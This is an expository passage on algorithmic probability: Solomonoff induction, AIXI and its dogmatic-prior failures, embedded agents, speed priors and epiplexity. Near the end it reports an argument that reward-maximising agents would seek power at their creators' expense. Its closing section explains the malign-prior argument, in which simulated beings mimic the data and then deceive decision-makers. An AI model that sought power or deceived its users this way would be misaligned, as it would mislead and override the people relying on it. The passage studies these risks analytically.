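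After a run of n ones, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^−K(n) to the next bit being a zero. This probability does not fall steadily as n grows, because some large numbers have short descriptions. A zero is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program can specify 1,000,000 in fewer bits. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum over all n is finite.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

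In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Putnam held that an ideal inductive method should meet both requirements. It should eventually pick up any computable pattern, because scientists would, and it should itself be computable, because otherwise it would hardly be a method.

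For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which its regret grows without limit. We can build the sequence one bit at a time. If the predictor assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. A program can carry out every step, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never assigns more than 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so it loses at least 1 bit per step, while a program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

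For the three-hypothesis mixture, such a sequence can be as simple as 0111111…. The mixture begins by giving probability 0.875 to a 1, so the first bit is 0. This rules out both "all ones" and "alternating, starting with 1". Only the fair coin remains, and it gives exactly 1/2 to a 1 at every later step, so every later bit is 1. The mixture never learns this sequence. Adding "a zero, then ones" as a fourth hypothesis gives a new mixture that is also computable, so the same construction produces another sequence that the new mixture never learns.

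One of Putnam's examples was the law that the prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Putnam argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would take this law seriously, and that a system of induction need consider only laws of limited span, under which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it.

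Putnam also believed that scientists avoid the problem by proposing theories. They keep a list of proposed theories and use the earliest one that still fits the data. If the true theory is ever added to the list, they will eventually use it and keep using it. Sterkenburg objects that this is a framework for many methods rather than a specific method. Once a computable rule determines which theories to propose and when, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it too. If the list stays open, a Bayesian can likewise add new hypotheses to a mixture.

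The conflict between a rich set of hypotheses and usable probabilities also arises in systems that assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic rather than to sequences of bits. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural systems of this kind produce probabilities that cannot be defined in arithmetic. The most natural way of weakening these systems makes the probabilities definable, but still not computable.

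### Levin's repair

A mixture of all computable distributions would learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that Solomonoff considered this mixture in 1964 and saw that it is not computable. This is because no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else. Some programs print for a while and then run forever without printing anything more, and no general test can identify them.

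Levin's solution was to include them. The same approach works for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, … that always return an answer. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. But a program can easily list all programs, including those that sometimes return nothing. The contradiction then disappears, because fₙ(n) may have no value to add 1 to.

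The cost is that the probabilities no longer add up. Consider a program that prints 111 and then computes forever without printing anything else. It contributes to M(111), but to neither M(1110) nor M(1111), so

$$M(1110) + M(1111) < M(111)$$

M is therefore a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than one. The shortfall at each step is the probability that the random program will print nothing more. In a 2008 paper summarised in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff gives an upper bound of k ln 2 on the expected total of these probabilities, where k is the complexity of the source. M′ removes the shortfall by rescaling the probabilities for 0 and 1 to sum to one.

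A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^−|p| each time a program p has finished printing x. The running total never falls, and it approaches M(x). Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable. M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and dominates all the others, so it predicts about as well as any of them. By Putnam's argument, no computable distribution predicts about as well as every other computable distribution.

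### Why the predictions are harder to compute

Predicting the next bit requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and approximating both numbers from below does not approximate the ratio from below. Suppose that after an hour the computer has found programs for x with a total weight of 0.012, of which 0.010 comes from programs that continue with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.83. In the second hour it finds a program of weight 0.008 that continues with a 0, and the estimate drops to 0.5. Later discoveries may raise it again. The estimates converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell at any point how close they are, or whether they are too high or too low.

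Functions of this kind are called limit computable. Leike and Hutter compare the procedure to an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. They also proved that no better kind of approximation is possible for M's predictions, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions from below. Then whenever M assigns a 1 a probability above 1/2, running the program would eventually confirm this, because its estimate would pass 1/2 and never fall back.

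We can use this program to build a sequence. We search through longer and longer runs of ones until the program confirms that M gives a probability above 1/2 to the next symbol being 1. The search must succeed, because "all ones" is a computable sequence and M learns it. We write down that run, followed by a 0, then repeat the search for a run of ones to add after what we have written so far. Repeating this forever gives a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, to each of which M gave a probability below 1/2. But M learns every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist.

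Leike and Hutter applied the same analysis to variants of M:

| Distribution | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Computable from below | Limit computable |
| M rescaled to sum to one at each step | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M without the programs that fall silent | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

The variant in the last row removes exactly the programs that cause the gap, but to remove a program, one has to know that it will never print again, and no amount of waiting can establish this. Leike and Hutter proved the result in that row only for certain universal machines, though they expect it to hold for all of them. They argue that an ideal must at least be limit computable, as M is, because otherwise an ordinary computer could not approximate it.

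### What an incomputable ideal is good for

Sterkenburg thinks the standard is too low and concludes that Levin's repair fails. The hope was to find a predictor that is itself a possible method and is as good as any other. A method consists of its predictions, and M's predictions lack the required kind of computability, even though M(x) has it. Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method doesn't help, because Putnam's construction works again at that level, given an imagined table of which programs eventually stop. The same happens at every higher level.

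The objection also applies in practice, because anyone who predicts with M has to stop the approximation at some point in each round and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it will never learn some computable sequences. If no program could make that decision, being able to approximate M on a computer is of no use.

If we give up on computability and value M only because it converges, Sterkenburg asks, why not use the plain mixture of all computable distributions instead? That mixture also converges on every computable source, its probabilities sum to one, and it avoids the question of what it means for data to come from a semimeasure.

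Solomonoff argued that M can serve as a "gold standard" for systems of induction even though nobody can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. Searching every line of play to the end of the game would give the best move, but there are far too many lines. Chess programs instead search a small part of the game tree and estimate the rest. One such program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly defend M as the best way to learn from limited data when computation is unlimited. They do not address how to trade data against computing time.

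The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because a long enough search of the finite game tree finds perfect play. But a computable approximation to M fails on some computable sequence however much time it has for each prediction. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate M rules out no computable method.

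This is a good reason not to treat M as a method for building predictors, but a weaker objection to using it as a standard for judging them. The regret bound limits how far any program can outperform M on the same data, and one can use that limit in an argument without running M. A mixture of finitely many computable predictors is itself computable and still dominates each member, so on any sequence its regret against a member is at most minus the logarithm of that member's weight. The mixture has no such guarantee against predictors outside it, and Putnam's construction always produces one that predicts perfectly on a sequence where the mixture does no better than chance.

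## AIXI, an agent that acts on a simplicity-weighted prior

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. The agent, AIXI, has a prior that weights all computable environments by their simplicity, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. A bad prior causes Solomonoff's predictor only limited loss, but it can lead AIXI to keep choosing bad actions forever.

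### Environments as programs

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the interaction between agent and environment as a cycle. At each step t, the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. In chess, for example, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 at all other times. The actions and percepts so far form the history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

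An environment ν is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and gives probabilities for the percepts. A percept may depend on the whole history, but not on future actions. This is more general than the usual setting in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), where the future depends only on the current state. In some environments, the agent can make mistakes that it can never undo.

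Each environment has a prior weight of 2^−K(ν), and the agent predicts with the mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which ξ predicts, from the actions, which the agent supplies. AIXI updates the weights of the environments by Bayes' rule when it receives a percept, but an action alone leaves them unchanged because AIXI does not treat its own choices as evidence about the environment.

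### The action rule

Suppose that the agent lives for m steps and wants the largest total reward. AIXI's action at step t is then

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[\, r_t + \dots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-|p|}$$

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print the percepts e₁ to e_m if the agent took the actions a₁ to a_m. The percepts before step t have already arrived, so programs that do not reproduce them drop out. This has the same effect as Bayes' rule. (The formula omits the denominator, which is the same for every action and so cannot change which one is best.)

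The square bracket contains the total reward in one possible future. Each sum over percepts averages over what the environment might do. Each "max" selects the best action at that point, because by then the agent will have seen the earlier percepts and can respond to them. The "arg max" returns the best action instead of its value.

An agent with an unlimited lifetime needs a discount, so that its total reward stays finite. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the return

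$$R_t = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. The value of a policy is its expected return, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ.

The rule contains no separate term for curiosity, but AIXI will explore if it expects the information to pay off. Suppose that staying put pays 0.5 a step, and that the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to deviating paying 1 a step and 0.7 to its paying 0. On a single step, deviating is worth only 0.3. But if the agent can go back, it can deviate once and then stay with whichever option is better. This plan is worth

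$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5\,\gamma = 0.3 + 0.35\,\gamma$$

With γ = 0.9 the value is 0.615, so AIXI tries the unknown option. It avoids that option only if γ is below 4/7, which gives future rewards too little weight.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence and what AIXI's optimality means

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. The score of a policy π is its value in each environment, averaged with the simplicity weights:

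$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here V is the value of π in ν at the start of the agent's life. The measure is based on the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The weighted average equals the value of π in the mixture ξ. AIXI maximises that value by definition, so it has the highest possible score.

Consider two environments in which the agent's first action determines all later rewards. In the first, which has weight 1/2, going left gives a reward of 1 at every later step and going right gives 0. In the second, which has weight 1/4, the rewards are reversed. Ignoring all other environments, going left has a weighted reward of 0.5 per step and going right has 0.25. AIXI therefore goes left, so it never receives any reward if it is in the second environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes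 that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent gets a higher expected reward under this prior.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that in some computable environments AIXI never learns to act well. Kim and Lee cite a more general theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, which covers every policy that never randomises. For each such policy, there is a computable environment in which its value keeps falling short of the best possible value by almost 1/4, however long it has been learning.

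AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. Suppose that a rival did at least as well as some policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Some program reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

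A high score does not require AIXI's full calculation either. With γ = 0.99, a policy that looks up AIXI's first 459 actions in a table and does anything afterwards scores within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would need an entry for every possible history of that length, so it is far too large to build, but it is finite. AIXI itself is not even limit computable, although Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a version optimal only to within a small margin is limit computable.

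### The dogmatic prior

Changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the regret of Solomonoff's predictor, but Leike and Hutter showed that no comparable bound holds for AIXI.

The example of staying put shows why, after one change. Staying still pays 0.5 a step, but now deviating is irreversible. The agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to deviating paying 1 at every later step, and 0.7 to its paying 0 forever. Deviating is therefore worth 0.3, and the agent stays where it is. Suppose that deviating would in fact pay 1. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same percepts for an agent that stays, so after any number of steps the probability that deviating pays 1 is

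$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.3$$

After a million steps the agent has learned nothing about the alternative and still earns half of what it could. Each decision is optimal given its beliefs, but these decisions prevent it from gathering the evidence that would correct those beliefs.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior produces this behaviour for any computable policy π, even "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. Writing this environment as ν_π, they form a new mixture

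$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment still has a positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is a universal mixture like ξ. While the agent follows π, ν_π and ξ predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change. After rescaling, ν_π has a weight of 1/(1 + ε). Deviating from π has value 0 in ν_π and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, this is less than 0.01, and AIXI will follow π as long as π's expected return is above 0.01.

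*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a second construction, for sets of environments that do not contain the mixture. Each environment has a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. Moving most of each environment's weight to its copy has the same effect on the agent as the first construction.

The dogmatic machine can be very close to the original. With ε = 0.01, a translator of about 7 bits is enough to run the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe π, ε and the original machine. Switching to the dogmatic machine would add only about 7 bits to a predictor's total loss, but it could cause an agent to lose nearly all its reward.

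Leike and Hutter illustrate the harm a dogmatic prior can do with a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π does too, and guessing at random would do better. An agent that maximises only the next reward is immune, because the threat of later punishment does not affect its choices.

In "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure defined by another. The lowest score is as hard to reach as the highest, because an agent would have to avoid reward as skilfully as AIXI pursues it. Conversely, any computable policy scores close to the maximum when the measure uses a suitable universal prior.

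A different machine can make AIXI indifferent between all its actions. If the agent lives for m steps and has two actions, the machine can use the first m random bits of each program to decide at which steps to swap the two actions. Every sequence of actions then leads to the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and works only for that lifetime. They leave open which machines are natural, and conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

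### Why prediction is safer than action

A passive predictor with the same prior does not get stuck in this way, because its predictions do not affect the data it receives. Suppose someone else decides when to deviate, and the learner only forecasts the rewards. The first time that person deviates and receives 1, the probability of the correct hypothesis rises from 0.3 to 1. If that probability had started at 2^−1000, the learner would have incurred a log loss of 1,000 bits on that observation and then predicted correctly.

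AIXI keeps part of this advantage. As it follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. It therefore learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it never tries. In the example, it correctly expects a reward of 0.5 per step from staying put.

### Exploration and its costs

The difficulty comes from traps, which are situations the agent cannot leave. A Bayesian agent does much better in what Leike and Hutter call ergodic Markov decision processes, where it can recover from any mistake. If its effective horizon also grows without limit, its value approaches the best possible. Without this assumption, a designer can add exploration that the action rule would not choose.

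Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) adds an exploration component to the Bayesian agent. In every computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero, for any choice of universal machine. But to achieve this, BayesExp has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The criterion also compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent can therefore satisfy it by falling into a trap where every action gives zero reward, because every action is then optimal.

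Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the return that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. It learns from the returns that followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible value. The proof assumes that the mixture contains the true distribution of the agent's returns, which depends on how the agent behaves.

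Random exploration also has a cost, as the irreversible version of the example shows. With τ = 0.01 and two actions, the agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of deviating at each step. If it would otherwise stay put, then with γ = 0.99 the values are as follows:

| Policy | Value if deviating pays 1 | Value if deviating pays 0 forever | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
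| Deviate at once | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Stay, with random exploration | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The random explorer is certain to deviate eventually, and from then on it meets the criterion in both cases, even if it receives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that always stays has the highest expected value but fails the criterion if deviating gives a reward of 1. Eventual optimality and good expected results are therefore different goals, and Leike and Hutter leave open which criterion a generally intelligent agent should meet.

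### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, but no program can compute AIXI. Its hypotheses therefore cannot contain AIXI itself or another AIXI, and none of them can describe its own reasoning as taking place inside the world.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Their proof assumes that each player gives the others' actual strategies positive prior weight, a condition called a grain of truth. AIXI agents that play one another do not satisfy this condition.

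Adding the missing strategies to each player's list does not solve the problem. If player 1 adds player 2's strategy, player 1's predictions change, which may change its own best strategy. Player 2 must then add this new strategy, which may change player 2's best strategy, and so on. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

Fallenstein and colleagues constructed such a set in 2015 using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Programs can query the oracle about whether a given program, even one that uses the oracle, will print a 1 with a probability above a given number. This could lead to a contradiction, because a program could query whether it will itself print a 1 with probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the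 number in the query. If it answers this program with a fair coin toss, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues remove the separation between agent and environment. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent predicts both and uses both to update the weights of its hypotheses. Its own action can then be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that work in a similar way.

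Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so an agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect. If the agent instead takes its own choice as evidence that the other player will do the same, with probability p, then cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.6p and defecting has one of 1 − 0.8p. Cooperating is therefore better if p is above about 0.71.

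This reasoning relies on evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action by the outcomes it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. An agent that followed causal decision theory would consider only what the action causes, and would defect even against its copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory partly because it makes cooperation possible, so the result depends on this choice as well as on modelling the agent as part of its world.

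If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, encoding two copies of it in a universe takes little more than 1,000 bits, while encoding two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. A simplicity prior therefore strongly favours universes whose agents share code. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy and its environment are never independent, for any universal machine.

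They also construct a predictor for such agents, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture over all programs that can query the mixture itself. They prove that a consistent version exists. Agents that plan with it belong to their own set of hypotheses if they look only finitely many steps ahead at any time. With a reflective oracle, this also holds for agents that plan over an unlimited future. These agents meet the grain-of-truth condition, so their predictions converge to the truth about what they and the other agents actually do.

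If the inductor-based agents also look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time, groups of them approach a "subjective" equilibrium, as groups of the oracle-based agents do. In this equilibrium, each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, and almost nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

An agent in such an equilibrium can still be dogmatic, because it may be wrong about actions that nobody tries. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead. For some universal machine and some computable environment, such an agent never learns to act optimally even by its own predictions, although the truth is among its hypotheses. They leave exploration by embedded agents to future work.

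*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents with limited computing power. The agent is a small machine that runs inside a larger computation, as a pattern of cells runs inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose simple local rules can carry out any computation. The agent always has less capacity than its world. It aims for behaviour that becomes more complex but stays predictable from its past behaviour, and an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this standard.

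### Approximations and recent uses

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a computable approximation to AIXI. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over simple prediction trees, and the exhaustive search over futures with random sampling. The agent learned small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues call such methods an active area of research, but say that the theory has arguably not been a main driver of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own for an engineer to build a modern combustion engine.

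They use AIXI, which has the highest Legg–Hutter score, mainly as the theoretical upper limit of a scale. Below it are human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), which their report defines as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which it defines as better performance than large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They use the score to motivate these definitions but do not calculate it for any system.

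Leike and Hutter's results weaken this view, because each universal machine gives a different scale with a different agent at the top. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest addressing this by training on large amounts of data from relevant sources. This seems reasonable for an informal scale, but it makes the upper limit depend on a judgement about which environments matter.

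Researchers also use AIXI to study the goals of advanced agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an argument that an agent which maximises reward would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. The paper extends AIXI to agents that maximise utility functions other than reward, as long as these are continuous functions of the history, so that researchers can study how such agents would behave.

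## Counting running time as well as length

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI weight a program by its length, regardless of how long it takes to run. A one-line program can count to 2^200 before it prints anything. At a billion billion steps per second, the count would take about 10^42 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. No real reasoner can use a hypothesis like that. The usual remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well as length.

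### Levin's exchange rate between bits and steps

Leonid Levin, who put Solomonoff's prior on a sound footing, also proposed a measure of complexity that adds the two costs together. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, then

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p, x) \,\}$$

Doubling a program's running time adds as much to its total under Kt as making it one bit longer. Suppose that one program for x has 20 bits and takes 2^40 steps, while another has 50 bits and takes only 2^5 steps once the machine has read it. The first is far better by length alone. But its total under Kt is 20 + 40 = 60, and the second program's is 50 + 5 = 55, so the second is better under Kt.

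Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains x and prints it sets an upper limit on Kt(x). Only finitely many programs could beat that limit, and each has only a limited number of steps to do so, so a computer can try them all.

The logarithm comes from a procedure called Levin search, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length |p| up to i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 3, for example, the two 1-bit programs run for four steps each, the four 2-bit programs for two, and the eight 3-bit programs for one. Each length uses 8 steps, for a total of 24. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so in the earlier example the 50-bit program finishes in phase 55 and the 20-bit program in phase 60.

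Levin search can solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. The computer checks each output and stops at the first correct one. If the 50-bit program has the best combination of length and running time among those that solve the problem, the search takes up to 4 × 10^18 steps, about 10^17 times as many as the program alone. This factor doubles with each extra bit of program but hardly changes with the size of the problem. In theory, the search is therefore nearly as good as the best program for large problems, but in practice the factor makes it far too slow.

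### Speed priors

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned Levin search into a prior, the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general results about how well it predicts, and compared it with a variant of their own:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p, x)}$$

This is Solomonoff's sum with each program's weight divided by its running time. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior differs only in having 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|), so length counts twice. In the example above, the fast 50-bit program has 32 times the weight of the slow 20-bit one under the variant, but under Schmidhuber's prior the slow program has about 34 million times the weight of the fast one.

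Both still favour speed. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most about 1/t. As a sequence grows, programs much slower than the fastest one contribute a share of the total that shrinks towards zero.

The variant's regret against a program is at most the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. For a 100-bit program that needs n³ steps to print n bits, the regret after a million bits is at most 100 + 60 = 160 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's predictor. Someone who always guesses the bit to which the variant assigns the higher probability therefore makes at most 160 mistakes in a million.

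Filan and colleagues extend this to random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If a predictor that knows the source makes E wrong guesses among the first n, their predictor makes at most E plus terms of order √(E log n) and log n. The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that reproduces coin tosses needs about one bit per toss, and because this prior counts length twice, the resulting bound includes an extra loss of one bit per toss, which is too large to guarantee anything.

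| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant based on Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors on patterns that take polynomial time | Proved | Proved |
| Good predictions for random sources that take polynomial time | Open | Proved |
| Time to compute, for any string | At most exponential | At most doubly exponential |
| Time to compute, along a polynomial-time pattern | Polynomial | At most exponential |

Unlike M, both priors are computable to any desired accuracy, but computing them is still far from practical. For a string of 100 bits, the procedure for Schmidhuber's prior can take more than 2^200 steps, as many as the counting program at the start of this section.

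Putnam's diagonal argument shows why neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on all strings. If either could, so could the sequence that Putnam's construction builds to make its predictions fail, but both priors make few errors on sequences computable in polynomial time. Fixing limits on program length and running time in advance avoids this problem. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor for all sources within such limits. Its guarantee holds only within the chosen limits, whereas the Kt variant's guarantee covers every polynomial time bound.

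### What a time-limited observer can extract

Kt counts the time it takes to run a program but not the time it takes to find it. The difference can be very large, as pseudorandom generators show. These programs stretch a short random seed of, say, 200 bits into a million bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Their existence is an assumption of modern cryptography. The million bits have low K and low Kt because a short, fast program can print them from the seed. But an observer without the seed may have to try 2^200 possibilities to find it, and until then can do no better than guess.

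Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of structure for such observers. Let X be random data, and consider only programs P that can compute the probability of any data set, and draw samples, within T steps. Among these, choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that repeats 01 is low in both. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for a polynomial-time observer. To give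 these outputs more probability than other strings, P would have to recognise them, and searching for the seed would exceed its time limit.

Nobody can search all programs of this kind, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, which searches a restricted set of programs in limited time. The simplest estimate adds up the gap between the loss and its final value throughout training. The sum is small if a network learns nothing or learns everything at once, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method encodes a training run in which one network learns from another. It usually gives values several times smaller but ranks data sets similarly. Both estimates depend on the type of network and the training method.

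Their main experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are 0 or 1 and change together, with each new value depending on the cell and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a complete rule. The researchers trained networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates:

| Rule | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
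|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | No progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Slow, continued progress | Medium | High |

The three programs that generate the data have almost the same length and running time, so neither K nor Kt can explain the difference. Under rule 54, recognisable shapes travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn to track them. Rule 30 produced nothing that the network could learn in the time available.

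The order of the data also matters to an observer with limited time, although the total information would be the same in either order if time were unlimited. Networks that predicted the moves of a chess game after seeing the final board ended with a higher loss than when the moves came first, but they also learned more structure. They later did better at judging which side had the advantage in a position.

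### The malign-prior argument

Ignoring running time also raises the worry that the universal prior M is "malign". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued this in 2016, on the grounds that some of M's short programs simulate worlds whose inhabitants would try to manipulate anyone who relies on M. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument and the main objections.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which this would matter. People give the predictor data from a sensor and ask for the next bits, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They then let the prediction influence what they do. The argument that such a prediction is unsafe has five premises:

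1. Some very short programs simulate whole worlds, and M does not penalise the time this takes.
2. Intelligent beings with goals evolve in some of these worlds.
3. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere base decisions on M, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They can control the part of their world that the program copies to its output.
5. The resulting programs are about as short as the honest explanations of the same data, or shorter.

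The beings would match the output to the real data until an important decision came up, and would then output whatever served their goals. Until then, the data cannot change the ratio of their program's weight to an honest program's. If their program is 10 bits shorter, it has about 1,000 times the weight. The deception needs no extra code, because the beings devise it themselves.

For the first two premises, Xu considers Conway's Game of Life. Its rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 more could say which cell to read and when, for a total of about 16. The guess about the starting pattern is weak, because the known small patterns do much less than evolve. A 10-cell pattern can grow forever in the Game of Life, and a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in a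 related game. Xu therefore allows up to 1,000 bytes, and the argument requires only one suitable world.

The third premise requires the beings to have both a motive and the necessary knowledge. Studying other worlds would take computing power that they could use for something else, and civilisations with different goals might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the effort is worthwhile if it gives them influence over many worlds, and that the simplest civilisation may outweigh the rest or bargain with them.

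It is harder to explain how beings inside a program could get the knowledge they need. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that M is incomputable, so the beings cannot compute it or simulate someone who uses it exactly. At best they could study computable approximations to M, and anyone who designs an approximation for practical use will probably penalise slow programs, including the one these beings live in. A possible answer is that one can often predict what a process will favour without running it, as an expert on a panel can guess which arguments will impress a government. This seems plausible for broad tendencies, but much less so for a long record from one particular sensor, which the beings would have to match almost bit for bit.

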